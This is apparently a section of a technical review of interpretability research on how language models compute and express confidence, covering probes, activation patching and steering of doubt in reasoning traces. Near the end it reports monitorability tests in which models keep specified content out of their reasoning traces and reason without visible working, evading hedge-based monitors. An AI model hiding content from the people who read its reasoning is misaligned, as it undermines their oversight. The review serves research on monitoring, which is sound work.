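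### Computed when asked, or stored with the answer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) compares two accounts of where a confidence rating comes from. In the just-in-time account, the model works out its confidence only when the prompt asks for it, by looking back at the question and the answer. In the cached retrieval account, the model evaluates the answer while processing it, stores the result in its activations, and retrieves that result when asked.

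The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer Google model, on TriviaQA. Gemma first answered each question. It then received a second prompt containing the question, its answer, and a list of ten confidence categories, with an instruction to choose one without reasoning. The two positions that matter in this prompt are the newline right after the answer and the final colon, from which the model generates its rating. Gemma processes text from left to right, so its activations at the newline cannot depend on the request for a rating, which comes later. If editing those activations changes the rating, the model must have formed something like confidence before the request.

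Steering gave the first evidence that models represent confidence before they state it. Kumaran and colleagues built a difference-of-means vector from 25 answers rated "Almost certain" and 25 rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the vector could not just separate right answers from wrong ones. The answers were a few tokens long and contained no hedges. Stated confidence rose when they added the vector at the newline and fell when they subtracted it, with the largest effects at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon worked best at layers 30 to 35, and steering one token after the newline had no effect.

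Kumaran and colleagues used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, to test whether the newline holds enough information to produce a rating. They first replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, and Gemma's confidence fell to the lowest category. They then restored the original activation at a single position and layer. Restoring the newline at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, whereas restoring the next token recovered none. Restoring the colon in late layers recovered nearly all of it, which is expected because the model computes its rating directly from that position.

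The newline activation might still encode the answer itself rather than the model's confidence in it. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues moved newline activations between unrelated questions of similar length. Confidence ratings fell when a high-confidence question received the activation from a low-confidence one, and rose when the swap was reversed. These shifts were larger than those from swaps between questions with the same confidence level, which measured the disruption that any foreign activation causes.

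In the last test, Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention, which carries information from earlier token positions to later ones, and measured how often the first token of the rating changed. They used both a short prompt with a 0–9 scale and the long one with ten categories.

| Connection blocked | Prompt | Ratings changed |
|---|---|---|
| Colon reading the question and answer | Short | About 10%, same as control |
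| Colon reading the newline | Short | About 21% |
| Newline reading the answer | Short | About 20% |
| All later tokens reading the last answer token | Long | 50% |
| The same, except that the newline may still read it | Long | 20% |

The newline needed access to the answer at layers 22 to 28, and the colon needed access to the newline at layers 30 to 36. Cached retrieval predicts this order. The colon hardly needed direct access to the question or answer, which is evidence against the just-in-time account. But in the long prompt, blocking only the colon's access to the newline had no effect, probably because the signal also travels through the hundred or more tokens of instructions between them.

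Kumaran and colleagues consider cached retrieval the dominant route, though not the only one. The experiments provide stronger evidence that this route exists than that it dominates, since restoring a single newline recovers only a quarter of the confidence and most ratings persist under each block in the short prompt. The second prompt also opens by telling the model that it will see an answer it gave earlier, which may lead it to evaluate the answer before confidence is mentioned. The tests therefore show that Gemma evaluates an answer when it rereads it, but leave open whether it does so while first writing it.

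The stored signal is more than a summary of token probabilities. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and activations at the newline explained a further 38%. Editing the position just before the answer, which determines the answer's first token, had no effect on the rating. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model makes a separate and richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But Gemma's stated confidence was worse than average token probability at separating right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75.

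The results were similar with Qwen2.5-7B, with a numerical rating scale and with mathematics questions, although the swap effect on one multiple-choice test was only a trend.

### The same tests in a reasoning model

Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, wrote a reasoning trace of up to 1,024 tokens for each TriviaQA question. Kumaran and colleagues then showed it the trace and answer and asked for a confidence category with no further reasoning. The experiment therefore covers confidence ratings given after a trace, and the newline comes after the whole response.

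Patching again worked at the newline but not at the token after it. This time Kumaran and colleagues had to corrupt the question and the entire response, because the relevant information was no longer confined to a short answer. Swaps also shifted the rating, mostly upwards. Magistral rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain", which left few low-confidence cases.

Replacing the newline's activation with an average disrupted Gemma's confidence ratings but had no effect on Magistral's. Linear probes predicted Magistral's stated confidence more accurately from its activations as the trace went on, and they did about as well at the trace's last token as at the newline. This suggests that information about confidence could still reach the colon from the trace when the newline's activation was replaced.

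The Magistral tests did not include steering, and they can't distinguish a private evaluation from a summary of the visible text. Podolak and Verma found that a separate model could reconstruct similar confidence scores from a trace alone. The signal at Magistral's newline may therefore partly reflect how hesitant the preceding text sounds.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

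A stored confidence signal helps a user only if it tracks correctness. In 2026, researchers looked for both quantities in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, none of which is a reasoning model. They trained one linear probe to predict how often the model solves a given problem and another to predict the confidence it states. The probes read activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Both quantities were linearly readable, but the cosine similarity between the two directions was below 0.04. For directions u and v,

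cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

A value of 1 means they point in the same direction, −1 means they point in opposite directions, and 0 means they are at right angles (orthogonal).

Orthogonality has a direct consequence for steering. If a researcher adds αv to an activation h, the reading along u becomes

u·(h + αv) = u·h + α(u·v)

Pushing a model along its stated-confidence direction v should leave the accuracy probe's reading along u almost unchanged at that layer, because u·v is near zero. This fits an account in which the model carries information about its chance of success but doesn't use it when it writes a confidence rating. The same researchers lowered calibration error by steering each rating towards the accuracy probe's estimate.

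A cosine near zero is weak evidence on its own, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space usually have a cosine near zero. Its typical magnitude is about 1/√d in d dimensions, or about 0.016 for Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096-dimensional activations.

Orthogonal directions can also carry the same information. Suppose one coordinate of h is +1 on easy questions and −1 on hard ones, and another coordinate does exactly the same. A probe that reads the first coordinate and a probe that reads the second have a cosine of zero, yet their outputs always agree. What matters is the covariance of the two readings,

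Cov(u·h, v·h) = uᵀΣv

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This can be large even when u·v is zero.

The researchers anticipated part of this problem. They compressed the activations to 200 dimensions and found ten directions that predicted accuracy and ten that predicted stated confidence. The average angle between the two sets was 76° to 80°, depending on the layer, compared with about 79° for random sets. They then removed one set of directions and retrained the probe for the other quantity. The confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its explained variance without the accuracy directions, and the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% without the confidence directions. Removing a probe's own ten directions reduced its explained variance to about zero. The accuracy directions also predicted almost none of the variation in stated confidence, and vice versa, with scores of at most 0.056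 on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction.

These checks make hidden linear overlap unlikely in most layers, though losing up to 28% of the accuracy probe's explained variance is not negligible. They don't explain why stated confidence is inaccurate. The models' ratings were largely unrelated to their success rates, and probes trained on two unrelated sets of labels will usually find different directions, so the separation between the directions partly just reflects the miscalibration. The accuracy signal was also modest. It alone accounted for 17% to 28% of the variance in success rates, while the corresponding figure for stated confidence was 59% to 78%.

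The checks also don't rule out a link in later layers. A later layer could read the accuracy direction, combine it with other information and write the result along the confidence direction. The two directions would still be orthogonal, even though they were two stages of the same computation.

The steering vector for stated confidence may partly represent compliance with an instruction to sound cautious or bold, because the researchers added notes to the prompt to get a wide range of ratings. These notes ranged from telling the model to assume it was probably wrong to telling it to trust its reasoning. Kumaran and colleagues instead compared answers that received different ratings under the same prompt, so the two "confidence" vectors may not be equivalent.

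### The reasoning contamination effect

The same researchers also asked the models for a confidence rating and a solution in a single prompt. Stated confidence became less well calibrated, and the confidence direction was no longer stable, with cosine similarities ranging from +0.26 to −0.63. They call this the reasoning contamination effect. Their explanation is that solving a problem produces strong activity related to effort, which the model wrongly treats as engagement, so its confidence rises on the problems that are hardest for it.

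The printed prompt doesn't fit the name, because the model is supposed to rate its confidence first and then solve the problem step by step. Unless the model ignores that order, it gives the rating before writing any of the solution. The activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any steps, so written reasoning can't have changed them.

The two prompts differ at that point in their instructions. With the joint prompt, the model may already be preparing to solve the problem, which would be real interference between the two tasks, but without a reasoning trace. The changed geometry may instead come from comparing tokens that serve different functions. The prompt that asks only for confidence ends with "Confidence:", so the next token is the rating, while the joint prompt ends with instructions for formatting the answer. Token position can affect the results, since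 in Gemma a shift of one token was enough to eliminate a strong steering effect.

Two control experiments would separate these explanations. One would replace the request for a solution with an unrelated request of the same length and keep the rest of the prompt unchanged. The other would ask for the rating after the solution and take activations there. The second is closer to how reasoning models normally state confidence, and the available evidence for that setup suggests the opposite effect. In Magistral, confidence became easier to read as the trace progressed, and Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models became better calibrated over the course of a trace. The contamination effect is best treated as a result about combined prompts in small models that aren't trained to reason.

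### Directions that transfer between tasks

*Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* gives evidence against the idea that a model has a different uncertainty signal for every task, even if stated confidence and accuracy have separate directions. The experiments used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, on factual multiple-choice questions. They first identified directions in the residual stream associated with uncertainty in the answer logits, the raw scores that the model converts into a probability for each option. A model that scores two options almost equally is uncertain in this sense, regardless of how confident its written answer sounds.

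The same directions carried over to other datasets, to stated confidence, and to delegation, where the model chooses whether to answer a question itself or hand it over. Steering along these directions changed how often the model delegated, so a signal found in the choice between answers can influence whether the model answers at all.

Ablation, which removes a direction instead of adding to it, gave weaker and more selective results. For a direction u of length 1, the standard form is

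h' = h − (u·h)u

This deletes the activation's component along u. If delegation depended entirely on these directions, deleting them should have disrupted it thoroughly. The weaker effect suggests that adding a signal along them is enough to shift delegation, but that the model can also reach the same decision in other ways. Magistral showed the same asymmetry when its rating survived the loss of the newline.

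*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* also finds evidence for a shared signal in the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Training the model to choose between answering and deferring made its stated confidence follow its answer certainty more closely, even though the training labels contained no confidence ratings. The directions associated with confidence reports aligned with those for answer certainty, and editing them changed the reports but largely preserved answer accuracy.

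In Llama-3.1-8B, stated confidence is thus aligned with one internal signal and orthogonal to another. Fine-tuning may account for some of the difference, but the comparisons also differed. One experiment compared stated confidence with how strongly the model favours an answer, and the other with how often the model is right.

### One shared signal or several

Certainty and accuracy come apart when a model reliably chooses the same wrong answer. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, measured both on multiple-choice questions that ten models answered without reasoning. Accuracy was the probability a model gave to the correct option. Output consistency was

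Consistency = 1 − H / log M

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. Suppose that, out of four cities, a model gives Sydney 95% as the capital of Australia and splits the rest equally between the other three, including Canberra. Its consistency is about 0.82, but its accuracy is below 0.02.

Yax and colleagues attached linear probes to the models and trained them together to predict the models' accuracy before they answered. The correlation between predicted and true accuracy rose to 0.73, from 0.04 for the untrained models' verbal ratings. However, the probes had often learned to predict how consistently the model answered. For Qwen3.5-9B on unfamiliar medical topics, trained confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Confidence was far too high on many questions where the model consistently chose the same wrong option. On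 arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training ones, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The consistency signal appeared early in training and carried over between datasets, while the accuracy signal appeared later and generalized little beyond questions similar to the training data.

A probe trained on right and wrong answers can also pick up the model's opinion of them. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, sampled answers from four instruct models and asked each model whether it believed its own answer was correct. This gives four average activations: A for correct answers the model endorsed, B for correct answers it rejected, C for wrong answers it endorsed and D for wrong answers it rejected. Two directions follow:

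Self-judgement = [(A − B) + (C − D)] / 2

Correctness = [(A − C) + (B − D)] / 2

They add up to A − D, the contrast between correct answers the model believes and wrong answers it doubts. Since belief and correctness usually agree, an ordinary correctness probe learns something close to this mixture.

Lu separated correctness from self-judgement by testing only answers where the two conflict. A correctness direction should score correct answers that the model judged wrong (B) above wrong answers that it judged correct (C), and a self-judgement direction should do the reverse. Between mathematics and questions about film actors, the self-judgement direction transferred above chance in all four models, while the correctness direction scored below chance in every case. Even a direction built only from correct and wrong labels tracked the model's self-judgement when Lu applied it to the other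 subject. These results show that transfer between subjects is poor evidence that a probe detects truth. They don't show how often a probe would mislead in ordinary use, because Lu deliberately selected questions with mixed answers and confident judgements.

The Llama-3.3-70B directions transfer well, but they were defined by uncertainty between answers, which is close to what Yax and colleagues call consistency. A signal of how consistently a model favors one answer could work across many kinds of output and still fail on confident hallucinations, where the model consistently favors a wrong answer.

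Stated confidence also appears to reflect more than an estimate of correctness. In tests of Gemma 4 31B with reasoning switched off, two probes read activations from just after the answer, before the model learned that it could withhold that answer. One predicted whether the model would later withhold the answer, with an AUROC of 0.94, and the other predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC of 0.66. The cosine between the two probe directions was −0.01. In behavioural tests of four reasoning models, including Gemini Flash 3 and Kimi K2 Think, stated confidence likewise predicted the choice to submit or withhold an answer better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset.

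The amount of sharing may also depend on when researchers measure it. *Confidence is Not Competence* (2025) describes a linear "solvability belief" that can be read before the model begins to solve a problem and that generalised across mathematics, code, planning and logic. Steering along it left the final solutions unchanged. A probe applied before the model answers can only detect something like the difficulty of the question, while a probe applied afterwards can detect an evaluation of that particular answer. The swaps in Gemma moved this kind of evaluation from one question to another.

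The evidence seems to favor a widely reused signal of how settled the model is, along with a weaker, more local signal of whether it is right. Different reports and decisions draw on the two in different proportions. A single signal behind all of them would not easily explain the orthogonal directions or the weak effects of ablation. Some directions also transfer from answer choice to delegation, which is hard to explain if the signals are fully separate. On this account, steering can easily move several forms of expressed uncertainty at once, but making them track correctness requires separate information about which answers are wrong.

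Nearly all of these findings about geometry come from models answering directly, without a reasoning trace. In a reasoning model, confidence can be read from activations throughout the trace, so a steering vector added only after the answer leaves the earlier confidence signals unchanged. Adding the vector during the trace also changes the text that the model later evaluates.

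## Steering doubt within the reasoning trace

Each token a reasoning model generates depends on the trace so far, so a vector that adds or removes doubt in the trace can change the final answer as well as the wording. Several groups have steered doubt this way, mostly in small open models. Earlier studies counted how often doubt appeared. Some studies from 2026 also graded the answers, nearly always on mathematics, so they can test whether the doubt helped the model answer correctly.

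### The "uncertainty estimation" vector

Venhoff and colleagues used 500 tasks that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote in ten categories, from mathematical logic to lateral thinking. Distilled DeepSeek-R1 models wrote up to 1,000 tokens on each task, and GPT-4o then divided the traces into passages and labelled each by its function.

The uncertainty vector is the difference of means, introduced earlier, between passages labelled "uncertainty estimation" and the whole dataset. For each passage, Venhoff and colleagues used the token just before it and its opening tokens, up to ten. The dataset average includes both confident and doubtful passages, so the vector represents how doubtful passages differ from reasoning in general, a looser contrast than doubt against certainty.

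This gave one candidate vector per layer. To choose a layer, they estimated how much adding the candidate just before a labelled passage would change the model's probabilities for the next token. Rerunning the model for every passage and layer would be slow, so they used attribution patching, which approximates the effect from a gradient:

ΔL ≈ v · ∂L/∂h

Here L measures the change in the next-token probabilities, and the gradient ∂L/∂h gives the sensitivity of L to each number in the activation h. They averaged the size of this effect over all labelled passages and, excluding the earliest layers, picked the layer with the highest average. This was layer 12 in an 8B Llama model, layer 18 in a 1.5B Qwen model and layer 29 in a 14B Qwen model. A high average means that the vector changes the next-token probabilities a lot, in whatever direction, so only a steering test can show whether it produces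 doubt.

Venhoff and colleagues ran that test on 50 new tasks. Adding the vector raised the share of tokens labelled as uncertainty estimation, and subtracting it lowered the share. They chart the size of the change but do not give the numbers. They did not measure accuracy, stated confidence or calibration. Some of the tasks, such as those on creative problem solving, have no single correct answer, and the 1,000-token limit would have cut off longer traces before they reached an answer. The experiment therefore shows that a vector can control how often these models write sentences of doubt, but it does not show whether that doubt is justified.

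Those sentences are identified by GPT-4o's labels, which Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge contain both false positives and false negatives. In one of their printed examples, GPT-4o labelled "Hmm, let's see" as uncertainty estimation, though it is closer to filler. In another, it labelled a sentence beginning "Maybe it's a city" as example testing and one beginning "Wait, perhaps" as backtracking. The uncertainty and backtracking vectors also had a moderately positive cosine similarity, so steering along one steers somewhat along the other.

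Another difficulty is that a model samples its tokens, so it may write "Wait" by chance at a point where it would usually have carried on. Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They used keywords such as "wait" and "verify" to find 541 points where the model began to reflect or change approach, and had it continue ten times from just before each one. On average, the model repeated the behaviour in only 16.7% of continuations, and 93.3% of the points were unstable.

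In their analysis, if the average probability of real reflection at these points is p̄, the averaged activation contains only p̄ times the reflection direction, while the noise stays the same size. A vector built from all 541 points would then have about a sixth of the possible signal. The problem may be milder in other models. In *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026), Qwen3-1.7B continued from just before 200 paragraphs that opened with "Wait" and expressed doubt again 96.5% of the time.

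### Confidence vectors found through entropy

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, looked for a confidence direction without labelling any sentences as confident or doubtful. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a list, here of 2,048 directions (w₁ to w₂₀₄₈). The training data came from traces that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B wrote for 500 mathematics problems, with one activation taken at the end of each reasoning step.

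To find the ones related to confidence, they gave each direction a weight Sᵢ, added the weighted sum to the activations, and adjusted the weights to make the average entropy of the next-token probabilities as low as possible:

minimise over S: mean of −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ, where p is computed from h + Σᵢ Sᵢwᵢ

The directions with the highest weights became the "confidence reasoning vectors". Entropy is low when the model strongly favours one next token, so "confidence" here means certainty about the next token, not stated confidence or an estimate that the answer is correct.

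Steering with these vectors greatly changed the style of the trace. On the 30 competition problems of AIME 2025, the average number of reflection steps per problem fell from 90.53 to 33.77, and backtracking steps fell from 35.50 to 5.93. Steps that had opened with "Wait" or "Alternatively" now tended to open with calculations. Accuracy fell from 23.33% to 20.00%, a difference of one problem, which is too small to show whether reducing reflection affected accuracy.

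The basic intervention is less like "adding confidence" than the name suggests. Zhang and colleagues either ablated the component that the activation already had along the vector (minus sign) or doubled it (plus sign):

h' = h ± w(w·h)

Replacing w with −w leaves the result unchanged, so neither version of the edit pushes towards confidence as such. On a set of science questions, removing the component cut reflection steps from 53.23 to 37.25, and doubling it raised them to 61.37. The edit was also made after the model's last layer, at the token that ends each reasoning step. No later layer processes the edited activation, so the edit can directly affect only the first token of the next step. The rest of the trace changes because the model continues from a different opening.

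In a further test, they tuned the strength of the top three vectors separately for each question while the model was running. This improved accuracy by up to 4.66 percentage points and used 13.69% fewer tokens. Because the strength was fitted to each question, the gain does not show that pushing every trace towards confidence would help. None of these experiments measured calibration.

### Removing doubt and marking the answers

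Vitenko steered Qwen3-1.7B in its reasoning mode and counted both doubts and correct answers. The method uses one helper model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. Vitenko chose 35 points in a single trace, each just before a paragraph of doubt. At each point, Vitenko edited the description's prediction of the next text to say that the derivation would simply continue. The steering vector was the average difference between the activations rebuilt from the edited and original descriptions. Vitenko added it at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens.

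For comparison, Vitenko built an ordinary difference-of-means vector from activations before "Wait" paragraphs and before plain ones. The table shows results on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems. The unsteered model solved 91.15% of them.

| Intervention | Doubt paragraphs removed | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector from edited descriptions | 88.9% | 31.3% | −3.05 |
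| Difference-of-means vector | 77.3% | 20.1% | −1.45 |
| Prompt asking for a concise solution | 29% | 23.9% | −1.75 |
| Random vectors | −5% to 33% | −7.6% to −5.2% | 0.00 to +0.35 |

Removing nearly nine in ten doubt paragraphs lowered accuracy by three points, so most of them were not essential to the answer. The drop was much larger on harder problems. Across the five difficulty levels of MATH-500, from easiest to hardest, accuracy changed by 0.0, −0.8, −1.0, −2.0 and −8.2 points. On 128 competition problems, accuracy fell by 3.2 to 7.0 points in four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters.

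The pattern fits the idea that models need more of their checks on harder problems, but steering had other effects too. On the competition problems, the 1.7B model switched into Chinese in 37% of its responses. Vitenko detected doubts by English words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", so the count would miss any doubts expressed in Chinese. Random vectors of the same length as the main steering vector did no harm on MATH-500, so the loss there isn't just the effect of adding a large vector.

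To see how often doubt repairs an error, Vitenko made the model give an answer before and after each episode of doubt in 1,000 unsteered traces. Only 1.8% of episodes turned a wrong answer into a right one. In 41% the answer was right both times, and in most of the rest it was wrong both times. Rare repairs can still matter over a long trace. At a rate of 1.8%, a trace with 20 episodes would contain 0.36 repairs on average, or about one repair for every three traces.

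A better intervention would remove redundant checks and keep useful ones. At least some of the information needed for this is present, since a linear probe at each paragraph break predicted whether a useful check would start next (AUROC 0.84). Vitenko switched off the steering whenever the probe predicted a useful check, but this preserved no more accuracy than switching it off equally often at random, and it saved fewer tokens. Building the vector only from redundant doubts didn't help either, because it was almost identical to a vector built from useful ones (cosine 0.98 to 0.99). The steering direction seems to represent starting a check, with little information about whether the check is needed.

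Zhuang and colleagues, by contrast, raised the MATH-500 accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B from 60.8% to 78.4% by steering against reflection. They built their vector only from points where the model returned to reflection in at least eight of ten continuations, and removed components specific to each question. An earlier method that used every keyword match reached 73.4%, so filtering the points improved the vector.

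Most of the gain over the unsteered model probably comes from a limit of 4,096 tokens per response, because a model that is still checking its work when it reaches the limit never gives its answer. Vitenko's unsteered model averaged 5,602 tokens on the same problems, which suggests that this limit cuts off many traces. Removing doubt can therefore raise accuracy when the token limit is tight and lower it when the model has enough tokens to finish.

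Steering can also use uncertainty without trying to change how the model expresses it. *USteer*, from *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026), adjusts its guidance using uncertainty signals measured during reasoning. It improved accuracy on mathematical and commonsense problems, whereas two methods with fixed, trained directions sometimes reduced it. The experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show how steering affected hedging.

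### What written doubt does for reasoning

*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "epistemic verbalization" for text in which a model expresses uncertainty about its own reasoning. The paper distinguishes this from procedural text, which advances the solution, and from self-correction, which may follow the expressed doubt.

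The distinction matters because a wrong derivation often contains no visible contradiction. If a model misreads a condition early on and then reasons validly from that misreading, nothing later in the text prompts a correction. Kim and colleagues found successful self-corrections in fewer than 1% of responses from six models without reasoning training, and nearly all of these corrections followed an explicit error. In four reasoning models, 22% to 35% of successful self-corrections began with doubt alone.

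They then tested whether doubt can cause a recovery in Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base, which write out steps but have not had reasoning training. They cut off failed attempts at mathematics problems at 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of their length and let the model continue. In some runs they first inserted a short cue, such as "Wait, is that correct?" or "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right." The cue gave no hint about where the error was.

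These cues recovered around 15% of the failed attempts. Continuing without a cue also recovered some, since cutting an attempt short gives the model another chance, whether the cut falls before or after its mistake. When the cut came near the end of an attempt, continuing without a cue recovered almost none, but the cues still recovered some. Kim and colleagues inserted text and did not edit any activations. They also used only failed attempts, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the same cue would make a model abandon a correct answer.

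Other experiments suppressed expressions of doubt in reasoning models. Kim and colleagues blocked nine words, including "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps", from the output of two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, and performance fell by about 10%. Because the models sometimes expressed doubt in other ways, they also fine-tuned models on 800 correct solutions that the models had written when instructed not to express doubt. The 32B distilled model's score on AIME 2024 fell from 80.0% to 43.3%, and the 7B model's fell from 50.0% to 30.0%.

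The fine-tuning result is striking because every training example had a correct answer, but it doesn't completely isolate the effect of doubt. Problems that a model can solve when told not to doubt may be easier than average and have shorter solutions, so the training could also have taught the models to stop exploring too soon.

Kim and colleagues also offer a proof that occasional doubt is enough to bring a model to the right answer. Let H be the entropy over possible answers, given the trace so far. Suppose that whenever H is above a threshold η, the model writes a doubt with probability at least ρ, that each such doubt lowers H by at least δ, and that no step raises H. Then

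expected number of steps until H is at or below η ≤ H₀ / (ρδ)

where H₀ is the entropy at the start. Kim and colleagues print a tighter bound, with H₀ − η in place of H₀, but it can fail because the last doubt may take H below η. Even the corrected bound depends on assuming that every doubt is informative while H is high. Whether real doubts are informative is an empirical question, and the proof can't settle it.

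They also overstate why doubt has to be written down, arguing that an internal assessment can't influence later text until the model puts it into words. But attention makes the activations at earlier tokens available at later ones, and Kumaran and colleagues showed that Gemma's confidence rating draws on an assessment already in its activations before a rating is requested. Writing a doubt down may make it easier to act on, because reasoning models have learned what usually follows "Wait, is that correct?"

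### Where "Wait" comes from

In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) counted uses of "wait" in the output of 120 models and training checkpoints. They were testing the common view that reasoning models discover the word during reinforcement learning, when stopping to reconsider leads to more correct answers.

One study first looked at 18 models whose developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet 17 of the 18 still hardly used the word. One 32B model's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, and it wrote "wait" four times in almost 2.4 million tokens. Other phrases with the same function, such as "hold on" and "let me check", did not take its place. By contrast, fine-tuning on reasoning traces introduced the word in 13 of 14 models whose base lacked it.

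Published checkpoints of OLMo-3, an open model, show when "wait" becomes common in its output. The word appeared 0.04 times per thousand tokens after the first stage of training and 4.03 times after the second, whose data included reasoning traces. The rate later rose to about 12 with reinforcement learning. This evidence on timing is observational, because each stage also changed other things.

Reinforcement learning can also remove a model's habit of writing "Wait". Kou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 solutions with sentences that opened with "Wait", and the model began to write the word 7.52 times per thousand tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word did not appear in a sample of three million tokens, and accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%.

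"Wait" is therefore largely a learned habit, and a model can become good at mathematics without it. This seems to conflict with the damage that Kim and colleagues did by training doubt away, but both results can hold if a model comes to rely on whatever way of checking it has learned. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers while it removes the word, so the model has a chance to develop another way of checking. Neither fine-tuning on traces without doubt nor applying a steering vector rewards correct answers.

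Even when a model writes "Wait" out of habit, the word can still be evidence of an error. Kou and colleagues tested this by taking correct partial solutions and making a copy of each with one arithmetic error. After OLMo-3's reinforcement learning, "wait" appeared within two sentences of 73.7% of the faulty solutions, up from 47.1% before, and 25.4% of the sound ones, up from 19.9%. The word had become a better sign of an error, although it was also more common when there was none. How strongly "Wait" indicates a mistake can therefore depend on the checkpoint.

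Kou and colleagues also found that a language model judge can disagree with human experts about whether revision becomes more common. The experts judged that OLMo-3's rate of real revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% over reinforcement learning. One language model judge, given the same sentences, found a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, while a second agreed with the experts that the rate rose. Other studies that use a language model to label doubt and revision could contain similar errors, including the Venhoff experiment, which used GPT-4o, and the work by Kim and colleagues, which used GPT-5.

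### Adding doubt and raising false alarms

Reasoning models often doubt correct work without being prompted to. Kim and colleagues looked at corrections that began with suspicion alone and asked GPT-5 whether the reasoning had gone wrong. GPT-5 judged that it had in only 24.4% of cases on average, ranging from 15.8% for Qwen3-14B to 37.3% for the 7B distilled DeepSeek-R1 model.

That figure, called precision, depends on how often the model makes mistakes as well as on how well it detects them. If a share π of the steps are wrong, and doubt follows a wrong step with probability H and a correct step with probability F, then

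precision = πH / (πH + (1 − π)F)

With Kou and colleagues' values of 0.737 for H and 0.254 for F, precision is about 24% if one step in ten is wrong and about 74% if half are. We would therefore expect low precision from a fairly accurate model, even if it expresses doubt much more often after wrong steps than after correct ones.

A fixed steering vector pushes towards doubt at sound and faulty steps alike, so it should raise both H and F. The model doubts more readily but gets no better at telling errors from correct steps. Reversing Vitenko's vector tested this directly. At low strength, it raised the number of doubt paragraphs per response from 28.7 to 53.2, but accuracy changed by −0.62 points (confidence interval −3.50 to +2.25). Qwen3-1.7B normally got about 45% of these questions wrong, so there were plenty of errors for additional checks to find. At the highest strength, it added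 almost 195 doubt paragraphs per response, 55% of responses hit the token limit, and accuracy fell by five points.

Kim and colleagues' cues helped because the team used them on failed attempts by models that almost never questioned their own work. A reasoning model that already questions its work dozens of times per problem has less to gain from an added "Wait".

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) steered towards more specific kinds of doubt. They used lists of words that express doubt or certainty to build directions for ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. For each word, they estimated the activation direction that makes the model more likely to write it, then subtracted the certainty directions from the doubt directions. Steering along the resulting directions could make models hesitate and lose confidence even on simple questions.

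Braun and colleagues also used the same four directions to predict wrong answers without steering the model. They measured how closely the activation at the end of the trace aligned with the directions, and multiplied this by the trace's average token entropy. Across three reasoning models and four sets of questions, the resulting score outperformed established methods. A direction can therefore carry information about errors when the model runs normally and still produce unwarranted doubt when a researcher steers along it.

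### When the trace no longer shows doubt

Natural hedging also helps people and monitoring programs judge an answer. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) examines traces from seven reasoning models on three datasets. The 25.4% of traces with no hedges led to correct answers 96.1% of the time, compared with about 80% for all traces. A score combining the balance of hedging and checking in a trace with the model's stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than semantic entropy did, with a tenth of the compute.

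Steering hedges away would destroy this signal, because traces would look equally assured whether their answers were right or wrong. If a vector removed every hedge without changing any answers, every trace would be hedge-free, and the accuracy of hedge-free traces would fall from 96% to the overall 80%.

A model may also leave things out of its trace without any steering. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracked the properties that allow people to oversee frontier models and found that many were weakening. One test instructed models to keep specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over traces of tens of thousands of words, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The test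 doesn't measure how often models omit content in ordinary use, without such instructions, or whether they hide doubt in particular.

The AISI tests also show that models need less written reasoning than before. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take the student an estimated six minutes or less. On the harder problems, a model could consider and reject an alternative entirely in its activations, and a count of hedges or a vector built from written doubts might not detect this.

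## Whether steering stated confidence improves calibration

Researchers can also steer the number a model gives when asked how confident it is. This number is easier to evaluate than doubt expressed in words, because researchers can compare it with the share of correct answers. But a calibration score can improve without the number becoming more informative.

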